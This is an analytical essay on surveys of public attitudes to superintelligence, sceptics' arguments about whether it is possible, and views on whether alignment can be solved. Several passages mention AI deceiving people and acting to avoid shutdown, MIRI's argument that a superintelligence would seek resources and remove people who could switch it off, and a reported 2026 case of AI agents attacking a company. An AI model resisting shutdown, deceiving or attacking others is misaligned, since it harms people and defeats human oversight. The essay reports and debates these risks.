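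Public First, a London research firm, asked Americans in 2024 whether trying to create a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than any human, was a good idea. Just 23% thought so, according to *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024). The other 77% presumably included people with no opinion as well as opponents. The survey also found that 44% had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build one, so they could hardly have campaigned for or against those plans.

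The researchers then asked people to suppose that someone built a superintelligence within thirty years. Of those asked, 47% thought it likely that the superintelligence would seek power for itself, and 40% that it would actively try to destroy human civilisation. Only about 30% expected economic growth to accelerate radically, and 18% expected an end to war. Many of these respondents were imagining a superintelligence that would turn on people, so their answers are little evidence of whether they would want one that did not.

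The most detailed survey is from autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 US adults, which the public affairs firm carried out by text message and online panel for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind that October's call for a prohibition. The firm described "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. It let people choose between refusing the technology altogether and waiting for proof of safety, and they divided almost equally:

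- 30% said that nobody should ever develop it.
- About 34% would allow it only after proof that people could control it and make it safe.
- 16% were in favour under current conditions. This group includes the 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible, and so about 11% who would leave it to normal business processes.
- The firm classed another 16% as ambiguous.

The same people answered a similar question about "expert-level AI", roughly human-level AI. 17% said it should never be built, 40% wanted proof of safety first, and 17% were in favour. Outright refusal was 13 percentage points higher for superintelligence, but support was almost the same. People comfortable with the present course of AI seem not to distinguish much between the two, whereas a fair number of the others do.

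About two-thirds of respondents called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many said the same of creating abundance. But equally large shares called loss of control and human extinction good reasons not to develop it. While 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, only 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. People may be less eager to abolish death than to cure illness, or they may distrust superhuman AI more than expert-level AI. The survey can't separate these explanations because the two questions differed in both the benefit and the technology.

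Two-thirds of the supporters were men, 39% were under 35, and 22% worked in technology. Opposition was strongest among people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% rejected development under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. This gap is weak evidence that informed people are warier, because the test gave marks for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, and people who already worried about AI were more likely to know such things. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to be more supportive, with 46% in favor of unrestricted development.

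Bryson Gillette ran another poll in late September 2026, of 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm had changed both the question and the group it sampled since 2025, so opposition had not necessarily fallen. Some of the 58% may object mainly to companies building it, rather than to anyone building it.

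Sanders and Casar announced their bill in the same month, and the polling firm Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against, with majorities among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). However, the question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters could not support only the pause. The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that many would have liked that option.

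### Polls about powerful AI

Other pollsters ask about "powerful" or "advanced" AI rather than superintelligence. Their results are weaker evidence of what people think about superintelligence, but some help explain the opposition to it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered US adults four views of what American companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing "powerful AI systems" until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% includes everyone who chose the other two answers or gave none, so less than a quarter wanted faster development. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, while 9% opposed them.

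Quinnipiac found that only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, and 45% had none. Seventy-three percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose the greater worry, 52% named humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents. A superintelligence that obeyed its makers perfectly would not reassure someone in the larger group, because they worry about the makers themselves.

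Public First also polled 2,064 adults for Politico in mid-September 2026. In that poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI models and 31% favoured continuing, according to Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22% were undecided.

People can want limits on AI and still want superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and nearly every advocate of a safe superintelligence would want one too. Many people also have mixed feelings about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries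 people should not cross, and 66% that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have agreed with both.

| Poll | Sample | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 US voters | Regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% in favour |
| AIMS, 2023 | 1,169 US responses | A ban on general AI smarter than humans | 63% in favour |
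| Public First, 2024 | US adults | Trying to create a superintelligence | 23% call it a good idea; 44% did not know that laboratories were trying |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; about 34% not until proven safe; 16% in favour now, including 5% as quickly as possible; 67% expect it anyway |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 US likely voters | A pause on advanced AI together with a ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
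| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 US registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% against; 61% expect little or no human control |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | A pause on more advanced AI models | 48% in favour, 31% against |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | The pace of powerful AI | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

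### Outside the United States

YouGov polled Britons in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Time magazine reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. That is close to the American figures of 2023, though ControlAI has much the same aims as the AI Policy Institute.

An earlier survey covered more countries but tested a much weaker claim. The research centre GovAI surveyed about 4,000 Americans and Europeans and reported in February 2023 that 91% agreed that AI requires careful management, up from 83% in 2018. AI Impacts cautions that these results were partial and may not be representative. Someone who wants superintelligence next year could also agree with the claim, so the result shows only that Europeans and Americans share a general caution. Neither poll covers Asia, Africa or Latin America, where most of the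 world's people live.

### How the wording changes the answer

Few people have thought about superintelligence for long, so poll respondents may rely mostly on the pollster's description. In 2025, Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations", and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It then said that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. This is a fair account of the debate, but someone hearing of extreme risks for the first time is likely to ask for proof of safety.

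Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, tested how much such wording matters. That spring the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and YouGov had polled Americans about the idea. In a very large YouGov survey, 69% supported the pause after reading a message in favour of it. Support was between 58% and 61% in later versions. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more neutrally worded question. It referred to "some" technology leaders signing the letter, where one YouGov version had mentioned more than a thousand, and briefly stated what other technology leaders thought. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed.

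Framing seems to have changed the size of the majority without creating it. Even its effect on the size is a little uncertain, because one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60% were still in favour. Rethink Priorities studied opinion on a pause, which is easier to understand than superintelligence, and framing may influence people more when the idea is less familiar.

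The description of AI can have a larger effect. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%. The description can't explain the whole gap, because the two pollsters also gave respondents different answer choices, and Monmouth's respondents were much more likely to say that good and harm would be about equal. But Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people picture a hostile machine. Most definitions of superintelligence describe something more alarming than a computer that thinks for itself.

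Polls that mention China get very different results depending on the wording. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and only 14% disagreed, according to Vox. Public First asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if this meant letting countries like China take the lead, and 43% chose the frontier while 35% chose responsible development. People may accept a risk of falling behind but dislike the idea of actually being behind. Polls on banning superintelligence that don't mention rival countries probably overstate the support a ban would have in a political campaign, where opponents would constantly bring up those countries.

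Poll results also depend on the chance to express no opinion. Support for the Sanders–Casar bill in the Data for Progress poll was 20 points higher than support for a pause in Politico's poll that month, but Politico's poll had about three times as many undecided people. Among those who took a side, about 73% supported the bill and 61% supported a pause, a gap of about 12 points.

Some answers are hard to take as considered opinions at all. Rethink Priorities worried about "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because a pollster has asked, and the surveys contain several likely examples:

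- In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question was about opposition. The two figures add up to 108%.
- 24% in that survey thought artificial superintelligence already existed in 2023. The institute had left the term undefined.
- AI Impacts compared three surveys on whether AI was already smarter than humans. The shares who said yes were 6%, 10% and 22%.
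- In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, but others had probably lost their way among the negatives.
- More than half of the people in that survey who work in AI supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was even more popular with them. Some must have supported both.

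The majority against superintelligence appears to be real, since different polling firms have found it over three years with quite different questions. But a ten-point difference between two polls may be due only to their wording, and so may a ten-point rise from one year to the next if the wording changed.

### Sponsors

Several of the organisations that paid for these polls wanted a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, a press release on the 2023 survey, says the institute exists to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to put pressure on lawmakers. AI Impacts labels the institute a pro-caution advocacy organisation. It also warns that Data for Progress may have an agenda and may choose whether to release a survey based on its results. Selective release could bias the overall picture even if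 every published poll were fair.

A sponsor can also choose which result to emphasise. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That 5% includes only people who wanted development as quickly as possible. Adding those who were content with normal business processes, arguably a better description of the status quo, would have roughly tripled the figure. Bryson Gillette's summary of the same survey is also misleading in places. It says just under one in ten adults favour expert-level AI under current conditions, but its own tables put the figure at 17%.

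However, cautious sponsors cannot explain all the opposition. Quinnipiac is a university pollster with no campaign to promote, and its respondents were as wary of powerful AI as those in other polls. In Public First's 2024 report, only 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, although the report's foreword is by Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who complains that the media regularly vilify AI and hopes that public support will grow.

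### Answering and campaigning

Hardly any of the people who oppose superintelligence in a poll do anything about it. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so if 30% of them want nobody ever to build it, that is about 80 million people. The Future of Life Institute's statement, which takes a minute to sign, had about 71,000 signatures worldwide by July 2026, fewer than one for every thousand of those Americans.

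Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, measures the gap more clearly. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Since 25% expected extinction but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues, only about 2% did both. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with the 6% of all voters who named AI. Expecting extinction seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats AI as a priority.

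These voters may still care, although Jain's title says they don't. A person can have only two top issues, and rent and medical bills are due this month. Others may feel powerless. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. It quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared that self-driving trucks would take his job but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to be built and only 23% expected anything to prevent it. At least 31% must therefore have expected it while rejecting its development under current conditions, and few people who hold both views are likely to campaign.

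Some of the concern may also arise only when pollsters ask about it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and that 4% thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Worry was linked more closely to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to beliefs about extinction. People may find it easier to picture losing a job than human extinction. Worry has probably grown since then, after the public warnings and AI hacking incidents of 2026, but Jain's figures suggest that people still give the issue less priority than their stated concern would imply.

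Supporters are silent too. If 5% of American adults want superintelligence as quickly as possible, that is about 13 million people, but there is no sign of a movement anywhere near that size. The larger group who would leave development to normal business processes have nothing to ask for, because several of the world's richest companies are already trying to build superintelligence. They might start to campaign if a government seriously threatened to stop those companies.

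## Does it seem too distant or too unreal to campaign for?

People might ignore superintelligence because they expect it only in their grandchildren's time, or because they think nobody will ever build it. The first reason weakens as the expected date approaches, even if nobody changes their mind, but disbelief can last indefinitely and usually takes an argument or an example to shift.

### When people expect it

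In June 2018 YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a version of human-level AI in which machines can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Respondents' median estimates of its likelihood were 54% within ten years, 70% within twenty and 88% within fifty. The public's combined forecast reached 50% in 2026, while that of AI researchers surveyed two years earlier, calculated the same way, reached 50% in 2061. The researchers had considered a stricter definition, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained so large a gap, because Americans in a pilot study also gave early dates for a differently worded description.

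Only 31% of respondents supported developing such machines, while 27% opposed it and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Someone who thinks a technology is as likely as not within ten years doesn't consider it remote, so distance is unlikely to be the main reason most of these people withheld their support. Expected harm is a more plausible reason. About a third thought the machines would be bad for humanity in the long run, including 12% who thought they could be extremely bad and might cause extinction, while about a quarter thought they would be good. The correlation between the outcome people expected and their support was 0.69, so either one statistically accounts for nearly half the variation in the other. However, some respondents may have predicted a bad outcome because they already disliked the idea.

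The 54% may be unreliable, because people with no idea of a probability often say something near 50%. The early date also doesn't seem to have alarmed respondents much. When the same survey asked how likely various global risks were within ten years, harmful consequences of AI tied for last at 45% in GovAI's published table of fifteen risks, compared with 69% for natural disasters. Many respondents may never have thought about human-level AI until YouGov asked them for a date.

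Americans gave even earlier dates in the 2023 AIMS survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a median guess of two years for artificial general intelligence and five for superintelligence, which would mean 2028, excluding people who said "never". These short timelines did not come with widespread enthusiasm, as 63% of respondents wanted a ban. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* adds that 49% thought AI was developing too fast and 2.5% too slowly.

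The explanation that superintelligence seems too distant fits the experts better. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI's founding workshop, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports these results and those of their own survey of 2012–13. They invited 549 people, including participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. The median date for an even chance of AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person was 2040, and the median for a 90% chance was 2075. Assuming such AI existed, the median respondent saw a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years, though the most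 cited authors put it at 50%.

Few of these experts thought human-level AI impossible. Only 4% said its probability would never reach 50%, though 17% said it would never reach 90%. The sample probably leaned towards believers, since 72 of the replies came from participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence. Even so, most expected superintelligence to arrive, if at all, after they had retired or died. AI researchers were then the people best placed to start a movement for superintelligence, but such a long wait gave them little reason to.

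The experts' predicted dates have not moved much earlier since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. The survey asked about AI that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

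| Who answered, and when | What they expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI conference participants, 2006 | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% over 50 years away, 41% never |
| AI experts, 2012–13 | AI that does most jobs as well as a typical person | Even odds by 2040 |
| US adults, 2018 | AI that does almost all economic tasks better than the median person | 54% likely by 2028 |
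| US adults, 2023, without those who said "never" | Superintelligence | Median guess of five years |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI that outperforms leading professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to fall around twenty-five years ahead, no matter when people are asked. Their experts gave a date about 27 years away and the 2026 panel gave one 24 years away, though the panel considered a more demanding kind of AI.

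The public may since have come to expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. These forecasts are about programming ability, so we can't tell from them whether people have also pushed back their dates for superintelligence.

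### Making it feel nearer

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast. Earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, or more favourable to limits on automation, a universal basic income or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth, but their policy preferences were no different.

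UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because people found it more credible. The forecasts also did little to change people's own estimates of when jobs would be lost, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to hearing a date than of how they would react if they believed it. It also concerned unemployment, and someone could be unworried about that and still care about superintelligence. But it gives little reason to think a campaigner could create interest simply by declaring that superintelligence is two years away.

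Time is only one part of what psychologists call psychological distance. In construal level theory, which Menon and Zhang used, an event can also feel distant because it happens in another place, affects other people or seems unlikely. People tend to think about distant things more abstractly. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a review of research on climate action, describes 36 interviews in which residents of North Frisia, on the German coast, spoke of climate change as both near and far, sometimes at once. An American who guesses that superintelligence is five years away may likewise feel that it has nothing to do with their own life.

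Researchers can make a long-term risk feel less distant, but the effects on what people want done are uneven. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, one on science funding and the other on attacks on satellites, in which an AI system gave participants a personalised simulation of a long-term risk. Compared with a text by an expert, the simulations made both risks feel closer by a little over a third of a standard deviation. They changed attitudes to satellite security by about half a standard deviation, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16 standard deviations. The satellite simulation showed participants how much their payments, navigation and messages depended on satellites, which many said they had never noticed. Superintelligence would be harder to present this way because people don't yet depend on it in their daily lives.

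### Disbelief

The clearest evidence of disbelief comes from a survey of 1,026 Swedish adults in the summer and autumn of 2024, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Two-thirds said AI would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, about six times the 11% who expected such machines but more than twenty years away. Yet 83% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, so respondents didn't doubt AI in general.

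The wording probably exaggerates the disbelief, because someone who expected a superintelligence that people could control had to answer "no". The survey also found that 72% thought computers and robots would never do all types of jobs as well as people, but Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers, too, give much later dates for automating every occupation than for outperforming people at every task. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. More Swedes expected an uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%), so some must have expected a machine that could escape human control but couldn't do every job.

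The researchers also sorted respondents into groups with similar answers. The largest group, at 47%, was optimistic about AI's effects on medicine and living standards. These optimists might seem the most likely to campaign for building superintelligence, but only about 11% of them expected an uncontrollable one, and the survey didn't ask whether they expected a friendly one. In a more ambivalent group, 42% of the sample, 65% expected an uncontrollable superintelligence. Most of this group also expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy, so the people who believed in superintelligence mostly saw AI as a source of trouble.

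One reason for disbelief may be that people lack examples. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by asking people whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. The letters they tested are more common in third position, but most people chose the first because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who had to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than those who imagined headaches and muscle pains.

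People can easily picture a robot with a gun, but it is hard to picture a mind that does better science than every scientist. The availability heuristic, by which people judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily, may therefore make the hostile robots of films seem more likely and a beneficial superintelligence less likely. That would produce more opponents than advocates.

The absurdity heuristic is Yudkowsky's name for treating something as impossible because it is so unlike anything familiar. It has much less experimental support than the availability heuristic, and the people who use the term usually believe in superintelligence themselves, so it can be a convenient way to dismiss critics. *I Can See Clearly Now*, a study of imagined climate disasters, gives it some indirect support. People who found the event they imagined more realistic also saw climate change as a greater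 risk to society (correlation 0.36). Perceived risk was less closely related to how far away in time the event felt (−0.15). These correlations don't show whether realism made people worry or worry made the event seem realistic.

### Reasoned scepticism

Some people have thought carefully about superintelligence and still don't expect it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, denies in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is a single quantity that can go up. He observes that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He therefore thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects many kinds of artificial mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others, and argues that a general machine can't outperform specialised ones at everything.

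Kelly is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. Bostrom's definition compares performance field by field, so a system could qualify even if nobody could give it one overall score. The squirrel's memory doesn't stop people from building a road through its wood. Since 2017, general language models have taken over translation, programming and many other tasks that once needed separate programs. Specialised systems still lead in some fields, such as chess, so Kelly's trade-off has not disappeared.

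Kelly also found no evidence that AI's abilities, as opposed to the resources spent on it, were growing exponentially. There is now some evidence from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks an AI model can complete. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks are mostly in software. Spending on AI also grew enormously in those years, so Kelly could still say that exponential growth in effort produced the progress.

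His argument about "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, has held up better. Nobody can cure ageing just by thinking about it, because cells take time to grow and experiments on living people take years. A superintelligence might choose better experiments and run many at once, but some delay would remain. This affects the case for building superintelligence even if it can be built, because Bostrom's patients would have to survive until the treatments worked to live the 1,400 years he describes.

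Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made a sceptical case in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He doubted that intelligence brings as much power as believers suppose. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in 1932. He added that the AI successes of the time came from feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, with no sign of programs redesigning themselves. He also thought the idea was best avoided because it resembled a religion and encouraged clever people to imagine that they were saving the universe.

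The animal examples are less reassuring than they sound. One person may fail to control a cat, but people collectively decide where cats live and whether they breed, and Australian farmers eventually controlled the emus with fences and bounties. Cegłowski's description of AI is also out of date, since the leading companies now claim that their models will help to build better ones. The strangeness of believers doesn't affect whether they are right, but it does affect who joins them. Most people have no time to check the arguments and may reasonably judge an unfamiliar idea by its supporters, which puts a campaign at a disadvantage when its best-known supporters expect to live for centuries.

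The computer scientist Cal Newport has continued to argue the sceptical case as AI has progressed. His earlier essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* compared the subject to a bioethics conference where somebody lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anyone would clone one. A commenter who described himself as a superintelligence safety researcher agreed that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would not lead to superintelligence. But he argued that human brains must work by some kind of algorithm, and that running such an algorithm faster and at a larger scale would be enough. He thought a 50% chance of superintelligence within twenty years was reasonable, and pointed out that people plan that far ahead for pensions and infrastructure. He added that if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus,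 people should certainly discuss the fences. Another commenter replied that mind-reading must also be physically possible, but nobody seems close to it.

Newport wants to see a plausible route to superintelligence before he worries about it, while the safety researcher thinks a fair chance of it is reason enough. The researcher has the stronger argument about planning, since people insure their houses without knowing how a fire would start, though Newport's argument is stronger against anyone who treats the arrival of superintelligence as settled.

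Progress has weakened one of his supporting claims, made in the earlier essay, that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours, with 80% reliability. This is still far from superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, insists that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis announced that November, if it holds up, is harder to reconcile with a low opinion of these models, though a superintelligence would have to excel in many fields besides proving theorems.

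Newport nevertheless wants outside intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic. He believes that pursuing superintelligence makes the companies reckless, and he blames that pursuit for the experiments in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. He doesn't object to AI research in general. A person can therefore disbelieve in superintelligence and still oppose the attempt to build it. If a poll asks only whether companies should try, Newport would give the same answer as someone who fears that they will succeed.

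### As it came to seem closer

If supporters had been holding back because superintelligence seemed distant or unreal, many should have come forward in the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But opponents were much easier to find. In the AIMS surveys, people felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. Campaigners collected tens of thousands of signatures for a prohibition, and members of Congress proposed a permanent ban. New support came mostly from companies trying to build superintelligence, and some came from accelerationists.

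The polls don't measure this change well, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about building superintelligence throughout the period. In 2018, 31% of Americans supported developing human-level AI. In 2025, 17% supported something similar, but respondents could also ask for proof of safety first, and some who did might have counted as supporters in 2018. Majorities opposed superintelligence itself in both 2023 and 2026, which suggests that opposition was already widespread early on and has since become better organised.

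Superintelligence may have few supporters because most people still don't feel that it is near, in which case more may yet appear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate a 7 and electricity an 8. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. But distance would dampen opposition too. Opponents have organised nonetheless, although *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about human extinction, however well publicised, will not by themselves build a public movement for AI safety.

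Some evidence also suggests that people worry more when the subject becomes more real to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if it developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. The audience had chosen to attend an event about that risk, and a talk about curing ageing might have lowered their estimates. But the public has mostly heard about superintelligence from people who warn about it, including several of those building it, so people have tended to become more afraid as they learn more about it.

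The belief that superintelligence was distant or unreal can still explain much of why so few people campaigned for it in 2015. It explains much less about the roughly three in ten Americans who, in 2025, rejected building superhuman AI under current conditions even though they expected somebody to build it.

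## Do people think its risks can be managed?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys call alignment an important and unusually hard problem, and about seven in ten want more safety research, presumably because they think it would help. People who write about superintelligence disagree much more. Some believe nobody could ever control a superintelligence, while others believe ordinary engineering will be enough. MIRI believes that building one with today's methods would probably kill everyone.

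### Hard problems that deserve effort

A problem can be very hard and still be a good use of money. Effective altruists, who try to find out where resources do the most good, often estimate this by multiplying three factors:

good done per extra unit of resources = (good ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra unit of resources)

The first factor measures what is at stake, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. Neglectedness is high when little money already goes to the problem, because an extra dollar is then a large proportional increase. Multiplying the three factors cancels the intermediate units and leaves the good done by each extra dollar.

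The table compares two imaginary problems, using invented numbers. One is a disease that will kill a million people and already has well-funded research. The other is a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 800 million lives. A donor has $1 million to give to research on one of them.

| | Disease | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 10,000 | 8 million |
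| % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| % more resources from $1 million | 0.01 (current spending $10 billion) | 1 (current spending $100 million) |
| Expected lives saved by the $1 million | 50 | 8,000 |

In this example, safety research is 500 times less tractable than the disease, but a $1 million donation to it does 160 times as much good because far more is at stake and far fewer people are working on it. If other donors raised spending on safety research to $10 billion, the same donation would save 80 lives, and the choice between the two causes would be fairly close.

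Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million instead of one in ten would estimate that the donation saves 0.08 lives instead of 8,000. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible would set tractability at zero, so the donation would achieve nothing however much is at stake. Tractability could even be negative if safety research mainly helped companies build a superintelligence they still couldn't control.

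A high score also doesn't mean the research will succeed. If returns stayed constant, doubling the $100 million budget would solve 0.1% of the problem and lower the risk from 10% to 9.99%. The donor would consider the money well spent, even though nobody would call the risk manageable.

### Whether alignment can be solved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It first argues that AI won't stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games, surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, since a system can hardly complete long and difficult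 tasks without working steadily towards an outcome. It thinks these goals would very probably be wrong, because developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour and can't write a goal into it directly. The system may therefore behave well in training for reasons they never intended. Finally, MIRI argues that almost any goal would be easier for a superintelligence to pursue with more resources and without people who might switch it off.

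The last two steps are the most disputed. A system that imperfectly shares its makers' aims might still leave people alone, and current systems often do roughly what their users want. MIRI replies that companies can correct the mistakes of weak systems, but might not get a second try with a superintelligence. Aaron Scher, who works at MIRI, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, in November 2026 that "we don't know how to do that safely". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, calls extinction the most likely outcome. But neither thinks it is inevitable, and MIRI believes a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. MIRI considers aligning a superintelligence close to intractable for now, but thinks preventing one is only difficult.

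Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks more time would not help. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and earlier papers, he argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, even in principle. He reasons that people can't predict exactly what a much smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be as smart as the agent. He also argues that complete verification never ends, because each tool used to check a system must itself be checked. He illustrates the limits of obedience with the order "Disobey!", which a machine breaks whether it follows or refuses it.

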